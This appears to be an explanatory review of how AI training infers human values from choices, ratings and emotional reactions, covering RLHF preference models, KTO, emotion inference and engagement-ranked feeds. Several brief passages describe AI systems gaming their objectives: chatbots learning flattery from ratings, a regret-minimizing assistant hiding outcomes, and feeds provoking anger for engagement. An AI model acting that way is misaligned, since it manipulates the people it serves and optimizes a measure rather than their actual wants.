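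There is no such agreed standard for the declined bet. If the judge gives a 90% probability that loss aversion influenced a refusal, β will be almost zero and the assistant will learn almost nothing from it. If the judge regards the refusal as a reasonable dislike of losing, it will count in full. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. However, the experiments on loss aversion show that people give losses extra weight, without establishing that this is a mistake.

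### What raters are judging

A choice can also look biased because the designer has misunderstood what the rater was judging. Much of the early work on RLHF used short clips of behaviour, and researchers assumed that people preferred the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best possible decisions. If V is the most reward obtainable from a situation onwards, and chance plays no part, then:

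regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for every step. In one clip it moves two steps closer. Its reward is −2 and the best it can get from there is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip it moves two steps away. Its reward is also −2, but the best it can get from there is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The total reward is −2 in both clips, but most people would prefer the first.

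The worse behaviour can even have the higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car narrowly escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car is damaged during its clip, so it has the lower total reward. A rater who prefers the second clip is considering where each car is heading, and a designer who assumes that raters add up rewards would mistake this sensible judgement for an error.

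The regret model applies the Boltzmann formula to regret, so the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1). Knox and colleagues tested it with 50 people, who learned a delivery game with rewards expressed in dollars and then made 1,812 comparisons. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model predicted the answers better than total reward and tended to produce better delivery routes when the researchers used it to learn the reward function, but it left much of what people chose unexplained.

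Judging by regret can also reveal more than judging by total reward. If raters compare clips of equal length by total reward, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes none of their choices, so the learner cannot tell whether the reward for each step is -1 or 1. A van that loses reward with each step should hurry to its destination, while one that gains reward should never arrive. Comparisons based on regret would differ between the two cases. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited such comparisons, a learner can find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The proof assumes that raters judge by regret and can recognise the best behaviour, so it depends on restricting the planner, as Laidlaw and Russell's result about doctors does.

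Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. The algorithm then learns the negative of each action's regret and treats it as the action's reward. The best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less. An agent that maximizes the sum of these scores will always take the best action, so the mistake is harmless if the scores are exact. Knox and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF often works well with a poor model of how people judge. In practice, however, the scores contain errors, and if the scores around a circular route add up to slightly more than 0, the agent may go round it forever.

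Their argument also applies to chatbots. In RLHF, engineers usually train a chatbot as if nothing after the current answer mattered, even though conversations continue. Suppose a rater prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer because it will lead to a better answer later. If raters judge this way, the learned score already includes the effect on the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot can give the highest-scoring answer at each turn. The same scores would be misleading if raters had considered only the immediate answer, and engineers cannot tell from the scores alone which the raters did.

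### Changing how people give feedback

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get raters to judge the way a preference model assumes they do, whereas researchers usually try to fit the model to the raters. Using a similar delivery game, they encouraged some people to judge by total reward and others by regret.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, participants saw either each clip's total reward or its regret. Their choices shifted significantly towards agreeing with whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. This method could not be used in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the raters' choices are meant to reveal.

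The second method was to teach people to calculate either total reward or regret. This worked well when they then rated clips from the same game. When they rated a spaceship game with different rewards, only the training in total reward still had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people, since those trained to do it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already fitted the regret model fairly well.

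The third method changed only the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards total reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the reward so far and where the van had ended up. Instead, the question moved them significantly towards regret, which differs from that standard in a game of chance. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the size of the effects is uncertain, but the results suggest that wording can change judgements in ways designers do not foresee.

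Closer agreement with the model usually led to a better learned reward function. In one exception, people who learned to judge by total reward in the delivery game did so more consistently than the control group, but the reward function learned from their choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of total reward, which remains even when raters apply it more consistently.

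They aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check this in the delivery game because they had told everyone what the van should earn, but they couldn't do so for people's own values. For the declined bet, a designer could ask "Which choice pays more on average?" and most people who can do the sum would say accepting. If the designer asked "Which choice would you rather live with?", some of the same people would say declining. A designer who asks only the first question has already decided to treat loss aversion as a mistake.

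Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately collect more than one kind of judgement. People judging outcomes will say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and people judging decisions may say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner gets more information from both kinds of judgement than from either alone. So far this research concerns sequences of actions. Most RLHF for language models compares single answers, where the difference between judging outcomes and judging decisions largely disappears, so the researchers expect their methods to be most useful for training on longer tasks.

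Raters' choices also depend on what they think the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a rater who chooses it may lead a clumsy car to drive off the edge. The paper therefore modifies the regret model to represent raters as judging each action by how well they expect the AI to behave afterwards, not by what a perfect driver would do.

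They tested the consequences in a simulated grid with cliffs, where raters with accurate beliefs about the agent usually produced better scores. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who expected perfect behaviour. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, the raters who expected perfect behaviour produced the higher average, 3.1 compared with 1.5.

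The researchers also ran an experiment with people. One group first watched a self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

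Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, there is no reason to think one group valued safety more than another. The videos changed what people expected of the car. An algorithm trained only on the choices could easily treat the difference in expectations as a difference in values, and make the car drive more cautiously or more recklessly than the raters would want if they knew its abilities.

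Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations and regularly showing them examples of its current behaviour. The examples have to be representative, because a company that showed only the successes could steer raters towards the choices it wanted. Dandekar and colleagues count this as manipulation. Their remedy has the advantage of correcting a factual belief, since a designer can check how often the car crashes without deciding how much anyone should mind a crash.

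### Building prospect theory into training

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, describes how people evaluate gains and losses. They judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, such as the money they have now:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

When α is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and λ is again the weight on losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. Leaving aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, someone with these parameters would value the declined bet at 0.5 × 110^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −33. They would accept only if the possible gain were at least about $251.

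*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method for language models based on this function. The method needs no comparisons, only a label that marks each answer as good or bad, such as a chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The method treats a change in the language model as the gain or loss. For each labelled answer, let r be the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference model, usually the model before this training. A positive r means that the answer has become more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. In place of the power function, which caused numerical trouble, KTO uses the logistic function. The losses are:

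Good answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(s(r − z₀))]

Bad answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(s(z₀ − r))]

The constant s sets how steep the curve is, and λ_D and λ_U weight the good and bad answers. Suppose s is 0.1, both weights are 1, z₀ is 5 and r is 20, so this answer's likelihood has risen by much more than the reference point. The loss is 0.18 if people marked the answer as good and 0.82 if they marked it as bad. Training reduces the average loss by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

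The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so KTO largely ignores labels that conflict strongly with the current model. In the same example, a good answer with r 50 below z₀ would influence training about one thirty-eighth as much as one with r equal to z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because such labels are often mistakes, but concede that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from. Ignoring conflicting labels protects against some random errors, but not against a consistent liking for long answers, which a model can learn easily.

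In the experiments, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This held for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On one set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score from 40.0% to 53.5%.

By default, λ_D and λ_U are equal, so KTO has no loss aversion, and loss aversion does not explain why the model learned better. After adjusting for the numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally found it best to give good answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones. Human loss aversion would give bad answers more weight. When they gave bad answers twice as much weight as good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's figure for people, the mathematics score fell to 47.0% and a score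 for difficult reasoning fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. A programming score rose slightly, from 30.9% to 32.2%. They suggest that more weight on bad answers might suit tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding harm matters most.

The shape of the curve seems to have mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a straight line, the reasoning score fell to 6.1%. That is good evidence for using a curve in the objective, but a curve that limits the influence of extreme examples could improve training for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

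KTO omits the other main part of prospect theory, which is that people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out because people do not see the full range of answers that a language model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, put it back. They use Tversky and Kahneman's formula for how large a cumulative probability a seems to people:

Ω(a) = a^γ / [a^γ + (1 − a)^γ]^(1/γ)

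Here a is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. If γ is 1, people see probabilities as they are, but for most people γ is lower. If γ is 0.6, a 1% chance of the best outcome seems like 6%, and a 90% chance of doing at least moderately well seems like 70%. People therefore give too much weight to extreme outcomes, such as winning a lottery, and too little to ordinary ones.

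Liu and colleagues use this to help explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online training, the model keeps producing new answers and getting scores for them. In offline training, it learns from a fixed collection of answers, which takes fewer resources. The researchers argue that online training does better partly because its answers are closer to what people think the model is likely to produce. They also prove that clipping, a standard technique in online training that limits how far each update can go, is a special case of sampling answers with a human-like distortion of probability.

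They then made two changes to existing training methods. The first regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, which keeps the comparison current. The second takes the probability that the model in training assigns to each word or word fragment, divides it by the reference model's probability, and limits this ratio before it enters the loss. In their instruction-following experiments, they limited the ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48.

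On instruction-following tests, models given ordinary online training beat a strong rival 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline. The two changes closed this gap. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* gives win rates of just over 15% for ordinary offline training and roughly 25% with the changes. For one algorithm, the modified offline training ran more than six times faster than online training. In mathematics, the modified method matched the 59.3% accuracy of online training while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The results held only when the offline data were already good enough. According to Ethayarajh, the Chinese coding model GLM-5 was trained with a combination of the new method and online training.

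Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, and without it the method did as badly as ordinary offline training. Limiting the probabilities was still necessary to close the rest of the gap. But the theory of misjudged probability mainly motivates the limits. The updates follow from the more general idea that people judge against a changing reference point, so much of the benefit came from the change less closely tied to how people perceive probability.

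### What better scores show about values

In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a language model's answers as they do in gambles for money. They did not measure this, because doing so over so many possible answers would be impractical. For the instruction-following tests, a reward model scored the training answers and another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the results. The better scores therefore show that the objective trains models well, but they are only indirect evidence that it describes how people perceive probability, since a method can work for reasons other than the ones that inspired it.

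The same changes also helped in mathematics, where the correctness of a solution does not depend on how anyone perceives probability. This makes other explanations for why they help more plausible. Liu and colleagues suggest that human-like distortions may help because mathematical reasoning still takes place in human language. A simpler possibility is that the changes keep training on old data stable, whatever the task.

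KTO has a similar problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive text. A gambler knows when they have gained or lost money, but the "gain" in KTO is a change in the probability that a model will produce an answer, and the person who clicked thumbs-up never sees that change. A fairer test would measure whether a disappointing answer bothers people more than an unexpectedly good one pleases them.

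These objectives also do not change which answers are labeled good or bad. Suppose people label an assistant's advice to decline the coin toss as good and its advice to accept as bad. KTO will train the assistant to advise declining whether or not λ_D and λ_U are equal. Putting loss aversion into the objective changes how strongly the model learns from good and bad labels, but it gives the assistant no information about whether the labelers were mistaken about the bet. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* addresses that question, but only by relying on a judge's view of what counts as biased.

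Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when a language model did, which is some evidence that people like KTO's results. But people who judge a finished model can share the biases of the people who supplied its training labels. If both groups favour long answers or flattery (which chatbots have learned from users' ratings), the model that has learned the bias best will also get the best score.

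## Emotions as evidence about what people value

Choices and ratings show what people pick, but not how they feel about the result. Someone who declines a bet may sigh, shrug or smile when the coin lands, and an observer can learn something from this reaction that the refusal did not show. A feeling can therefore be evidence about a person's values, whether or not it is also part of those values.

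### Working backwards from a feeling

People's feelings about an event depend partly on what happened, what they expected and what they wanted. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, give the example of winning $100, which excites someone who expected $50 and disappoints someone who expected $200. An observer who sees the emotion and knows two of these three things can infer something about the third. If a friend opens a present and looks both surprised and happy, they probably wanted it and didn't expect it.

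Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write this inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs, desires)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel this way about the outcome. The second is how plausible the beliefs and desires were to begin with. Evans and colleagues used the same rule to infer beliefs and desires from actions, such as Alice's walk to the donut shop.

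Emotional reactions can show which of several possible motives led to an action. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in the review, participants read about someone who puts white powder in a colleague's coffee, sees the colleague live or die, and then shows an emotion such as surprise. Someone surprised by the death probably thought the powder was sugar, while someone surprised by the survival probably thought it was poison. A Bayesian model closely matched the participants' judgements of what the person had believed and wanted.

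In practice, an observer also has to infer the emotion from the person's face. Ong and colleagues warn that very good and very bad events sometimes produce similar expressions, and that people from different cultures read faces in systematically different ways. East Asian participants, for example, tend to look at the eyes longer than Western participants do. If a machine learns to read faces from one group's labels, its errors about another group may all be in the same direction.

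Knowing the situation helps. The researchers combine the two sources of information as follows:

P(emotion | outcome, face) ∝ P(emotion | outcome) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)

Suppose a friend has lost their job but is smiling. If 10% of people who have just lost a job are happy, 80% of people who smile are happy, and half of all people are happy, the formula gives a 31% probability that the friend is happy. In the 2015 experiments, the formula predicted people's judgements better than models that used only the face or only the situation. A later test of the formula, *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, found that people combine face and situation less fully than the formula suggests, and that individuals differ.

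### What guilt adds to a choice

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) studied a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

The researchers built a model of how viewers predict the players' feelings. It first uses a player's choice to infer what the player wanted and expected. In simplified form, the model assumes that players try to maximize:

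w₁ × (money won) − w₂ × (lead over the other player) − w₃ × (shortfall behind the other player)

The weights show how much a player cares about money, about taking more than a fair share, and about getting less than a fair share. The full model also includes how much players care about what the audience will think of them. It then compares the result with what the player wanted, what they expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It uses these comparisons to predict 20 emotions, with a formula fitted to the predictions of 554 people.

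The researchers tested the model on the predictions of another 1,512 people, who saw a photograph and a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". The model scored 0.854, where 1 means perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.762 when the researchers prevented the model from inferring a player's wishes from their choice, and to 0.663 when they removed every motive except money. People expected a player who split the pot to feel about as much joy as one who stole it and won twice as much, which a model based on money alone could not explain.

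Guilt can reveal a motive that a player's choice doesn't. Suppose the pot is $100,000 and a player is sure that the other player will split. In the simplified formula, stealing is worth 100,000w₁ − 100,000w₂ and splitting is worth 50,000w₁, so the player steals if w₂ is less than half of w₁. Stealing shows that fairness matters less to them than the money, but not whether it matters to them at all. If they look guilty when they win, they probably do care about fairness.

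Houlihan and colleagues compared their model only with what observers expected players to feel, and did not measure what any player felt. They note that people predict emotions well in some situations and make systematic errors in others. The study is good evidence that people share a detailed theory of emotion and that a machine can reproduce it, including its mistakes.

### Relief, indifference and regret after the declined bet

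Suppose the person who declined to risk $100 for a chance of $110 now sees the coin land on heads, so they would have won. An assistant starts by giving equal probability to the three accounts of the refusal, which are a careless mistake, a distortion caused by loss aversion, and a real concern about losing. It then needs to know how likely each feeling is under each account. The following figures are invented for illustration:

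| Account of the refusal | Chance of regret | Chance of indifference | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistake | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Distortion | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Real concern | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Someone who misheard the odds wanted the money and will probably be annoyed to have missed it. Someone whose loss aversion distorted their choice also wanted the money, but the distortion may affect their feelings too. A person who really minds losing might have enjoyed winning $110, but may still be glad that they avoided the suspense. Bayes' rule then gives:

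| Account of the refusal | After regret | After indifference | After relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistake | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| Distortion | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| Real concern | 16% | 50% | 60% |

Regret makes a real concern much less likely and relief makes it much more likely, but neither changes the probability of a distortion much. The assistant could better distinguish a distortion from a careless mistake by asking what odds the person thought they were getting. If the coin had landed on tails, almost anyone would have been relieved not to lose $100, so the assistant would have learned very little from the reaction.

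What the person regrets also matters, and a camera that only detects frowns cannot capture it. Someone who says "I wish I had known it would be heads" regrets the outcome, which is compatible with all three accounts. "I should have taken a bet like that" expresses regret about the decision, which is better evidence that the refusal was a mistake by the person's own standards.

The frown may also have nothing to do with the bet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it comes from an unrelated bad mood, and that such a mood would produce a frown 60% of the time under any of the three accounts. Seeing the frown then lowers the probability of a real concern only to 25%, whereas it would fall to 16% if the assistant knew that the bet had caused the frown.

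False beliefs cause a different problem. If a friend wrongly told the person that the bet would have paid $1,100, the person's regret is about missing $1,100 and reveals little about how they feel about missing $110. The "outcome" in the formula therefore has to be the outcome as the person understands it. An assistant that knows only how the coin landed may draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why regret needs an assumption

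The figures above depend on the assumption that people tend to regret missing what they wanted, which behaviour cannot establish. On the sign-flipped account, a person wants to lose money and fails because they always act against their own aims. Suppose this person accepts some other bet, loses $100 and says they regret it. They got what they wanted and would like to say so, but they act against that aim too and say the opposite. What people say is also behaviour, so a reversed planner can explain it as easily as it explains their choices.

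In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong proposes assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. Regret about losing $100 then means that the loss lowered the person's reward, which rules out the sign-flipped account, on which they wanted to lose. Armstrong stresses that such an assumption partly defines the person's reward function, rather than helping to discover one that observation could also have revealed. A designer can build it in by making the sign-flipped account improbable from the start, or by making an extra adjustment whenever the person expresses regret. Both methods lead to the same conclusions, but one may be much easier to compute.

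The assumption does not rule out some strange explanations of a person's behavior. Armstrong imagines someone who has an equal chance of being given a sword or an iPhone, and who says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the phone. Let u be the extra reward they get from saying they are happy rather than unhappy when they receive the sword, and v the same quantity for the phone. If they are rational, u is at least 0 and v is at most 0. If they are anti-rational, the inequalities are reversed. Neither condition determines whether they want the sword, because they did not choose the present.

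An observer who assumes that the person's regret is accurate can infer that the person prefers the sword. But the person might still be anti-rational, wanting the sword, wanting to lie about it, and failing to lie. The observer can learn more by letting them influence which present they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, they are probably rational. They could still be rational when choosing presents and anti-rational when talking about them, but this requires a more complicated planner. A preference for simplicity did not help by itself, but it now favours the explanation that they are rational in both, especially if they behave consistently in many versions of the experiment.

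Armstrong says that this "kinda" gives a good definition of human reward. People may say they love a present because a formal but beloved relative gave it to them. A commenter on the post imagines a person who regrets every choice, so their regret isn't evidence of what they prefer. The designer could count regret only in certain contexts, but describing those contexts would be complicated, which removes much of the benefit of preferring simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, but then the designer has to assume that their answers are true.

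He also warns against building a machine that only minimizes regret. An assistant could prevent all regret about declined bets by never revealing how the coin landed, without helping the person get anything they want.

For loss aversion, the assumption leads to a further disagreement. Ong and colleagues report that participants expected gamblers to react more strongly to winning less than expected than to winning more than expected by the same amount. Suppose the person who declined the bet does feel this way, and losing $100 would hurt twice as much as gaining $100 would please. A designer who takes their feelings as accurate will put the weight λ in the reward function. Another designer might reply that the feeling is as distorted as the choice. Both can conclude from the assumption about regret that the person doesn't want to lose money, but they can't use it to determine which of them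 is right about λ.

### Emotions and the stories people tell about themselves

Armstrong extends the idea beyond regret in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*. He argues that calling a choice irrational depends on a theory of what shouldn't matter. Nobody minds if someone wants cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food, but people do think it irrational to pay more for something after hearing a large random number.

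As in his chocolate example, Armstrong compares the effect of the random number with that of a seller's rudeness. Here he adds a case in which the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. He would call the random number's effect a bias and the public insult's effect perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between.

Armstrong thinks people distinguish these cases through the stories they tell about themselves and others. These stories treat a few complex emotions, such as shame, joy and doubt, as sources of real preferences. A small preference unconnected to any of them looks like a quirk that the person could lose without changing in any important way. Refusing to buy from someone who insulted you fits a familiar story about pride, but no such story explains why a random number should affect the price of chocolate.

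This suggests that designers should first choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and teach an AI system to recognise them. They would then give the system a large collection of people's statements about their values, which it would interpret using those categories. Armstrong admits that people also supply the labels for emotions, so the method still requires trusting them. He prefers it because he expects it to be more stable than letting a system invent its own categories, and more likely to reflect what people consider important.

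The proposal is clear about random numbers, but the declined bet fits more than one story a person might tell about themselves. Someone who sees themselves as careful with money might treat the refusal as an expression of their character, while someone who thinks they always lose their nerve might treat it as a weakness to overcome. Some people tell both stories on different days. Armstrong concedes that narratives are inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

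### Machines that learn from reactions

Engineers have already used people's reactions to train machines. In 2020, Yuchen Cui and colleagues presented EMPATHIC, in which a neural network learned to estimate how good or bad events in a task were from the facial expressions of people watching an agent perform it badly. The agent used live reactions to improve. The same network could also help judge a robot's movements in a different task.

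In 2018, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor trained a network on drivers' pulse measurements and used its predictions of bodily arousal as an extra reward for an AI agent learning to drive in a simulator. The agent learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning. This signal makes sense for driving, where a sudden change in pulse often means danger. But arousal does not indicate whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A passenger's heart may race from terror or enjoyment, so a system that used the same signal to plan a day at an amusement park might avoid the rides people enjoy most.

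Other systems predict feelings from the event, without looking at the person. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues collected about 61,000 short, silent video clips. About 13 people watched each clip and reported which of 27 emotions it evoked most strongly. The best model's top guess was among the three strongest reported emotions for 69% of the test clips, compared with 36% for always guessing amusement.

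For about 27,000 of these clips, people also compared pairs and chose the more pleasant one. The researchers trained models to give each clip a score, using the same logistic loss as reward models in RLHF. The best model identified the more pleasant clip in 87% of pairs, but put lists of three or four clips in the right order only 45% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Most of this ability came from earlier training in recognising actions. Without that training, the same model got only 63% of pairs right. The pairs were also relatively easy, because the researchers kept only those on which at least eight out of nine people agreed.

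Mazeika and colleagues then tested how well the reported emotions predict which of two clips people find more pleasant. A simple statistical model based only on the amount of joy reported was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With all 27 emotions included, its accuracy rose to 90%. A system that only sorts feelings into happy and unhappy would therefore lose most of this information.

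The researchers caution that the people who labelled the clips may not represent a broad range of cultures, and they discourage using the data in real products. Even with representative data, the models would predict how viewers react in general, not what a particular viewer wants. A late goal in a football match delights one team's supporters and dismays the other's. Newer models would probably predict the average reaction more accurately, but that average would still be wrong for most people in the stadium.

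### Feelings and later choices

If emotions are evidence about what people want, they should help predict what people choose next. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants repeatedly chose between pictures that paid or cost them small sums, and regularly rated how good or bad they felt.

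The researchers gave each picture two running scores. Q tracked the money it had paid, and A tracked how its results had made the person feel. After each result, both scores moved part of the way towards the latest value, so recent results counted most. Leaving aside a term for habit, the probability of choosing picture a over picture b was:

σ(β_Q × [Q(a) − Q(b)] + β_A × [A(a) − A(b)])

This is the Boltzmann model with a separate term for feelings. If past feelings made no difference beyond the money, β_A would be zero. In all three experiments it was clearly above zero:

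| Experiment | People recruited | Weight on past money (β_Q) | Weight on past feelings (β_A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 191 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 421 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The relative size of the weights depends on the task. In the first two experiments, some pictures paid better than others, which favoured money as a predictor. In the third, all the pictures paid the same on average, although participants did not know this.

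Two other studies also separate feelings from reward. In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded brain activity during social learning and reported distinct signals for unexpected rewards and unexpected feelings. In the gambling experiments in *Time matters*, both current and expected feelings predicted choices, but the strength of each effect depended heavily on the person and the situation. A designer who gave feelings the same weight for everyone would therefore misjudge many people.

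Feelings are also an indirect measure of reward. Parr and colleagues found that participants' feelings reflected the money they won, how it compared with what they expected, and what the other picture would have paid. The relative importance of these factors changed with the question. In the first experiment, when participants rated their general mood, comparisons with expectations explained about half of the pattern and the money itself about a fifth. In the second, when they rated how a choice or result had made them feel, the money explained about 70% and expectations only 4%. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the researchers had predicted that the more direct question would draw attention to the money.

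By contrast, *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* argues that how good or bad people feel depends only on the difference between outcome and expectation. If so, people may feel very little about things they value highly but have come to expect, such as good health or a safe home. An AI that measured value by the strength of feeling would underweight these things.

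Moods can also distort the evidence in a consistent direction. Parr and colleagues cite work by Eldar and Niv, who found that people in a better mood tend to value the results of their next choices more highly. A system that collected reactions mainly when people were cheerful would therefore overestimate how much they liked whatever they were doing.

The third experiment shows most clearly that a feeling can affect a choice without being a good guide to it. Before each choice, a box on the screen showed a gain or loss of $2. Half the time, participants received this amount whatever they chose. Otherwise they got the result of their chosen picture, which was a gain of 5 cents, a loss of 5 cents or nothing. Getting 5 cents felt worse when the box had shown a gain of $2, because participants had just missed out on the $2. They then became less likely to choose that picture again, although the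 picture had no influence on the amount in the box.

Feelings may not be needed to explain this, because people may have compared each result with the amount in the box, and that comparison may have influenced both their ratings and their choices. Parr and colleagues reply that this comparison is itself part of an emotional response, which depends on defining emotion broadly. Their better evidence is that people also favoured pictures whose results had felt better than the researchers' model predicted from the money and the box, so the ratings contained information that the comparison did not.

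The feelings help an observer learn what these people wanted because they explain why someone avoided a picture that paid as well as the others. But avoiding the picture did not serve any obvious goal. It earned the participants no extra money and did not spare them later disappointment, since the next box was just as likely to offer $2 whichever picture they chose. An assistant that treated their bad feelings as evidence that the picture was worse would have repeated their mistake.

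## Systems trained on emotional reactions: news feeds and chatbots

News feeds and chatbots learn from people's quick reactions on a far larger scale than any laboratory study does. A feed counts replies, clicks and seconds of attention, and a chatbot's developer may count thumbs-up ratings. Such a system can misread a reaction, such as by treating an angry reply as a request for more of the same. It can also provoke reactions by showing people things that anger or flatter them, and then learn from those reactions. Better methods of inferring values from feelings would reduce misreading, but they would not stop a system from provoking whatever reactions score best.

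### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with a plain list of the latest posts from the accounts each user followed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension, and the researchers collected the first ten posts from each list. The users then saw all the posts in random order and reported, for each one, what the author seemed to feel, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

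People choose whom to follow, so some of the anger in a feed is their own choice. The list of latest posts controls for this. The table shows how far the engagement ranking differed from it, in standard deviations (by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one):

| What users reported | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
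| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also promoted posts that were hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (+0.24). The posts it selected left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Readers also felt a little happier (+0.12). The researchers had expected this, but not the increases in anger, sadness and anxiety.

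Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, but users said they preferred the plain list for political posts. This is good evidence that engagement is a misleading measure of what people want from political posts, although some may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy a fight. For posts in general, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted.

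The study provides less evidence about whether feeds cause emotional reactions. Readers reported feeling angrier after particular posts, but this immediate effect may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. But that study could not detect a slower process in which writers learn that angry posts get attention and everybody's feed becomes angrier.

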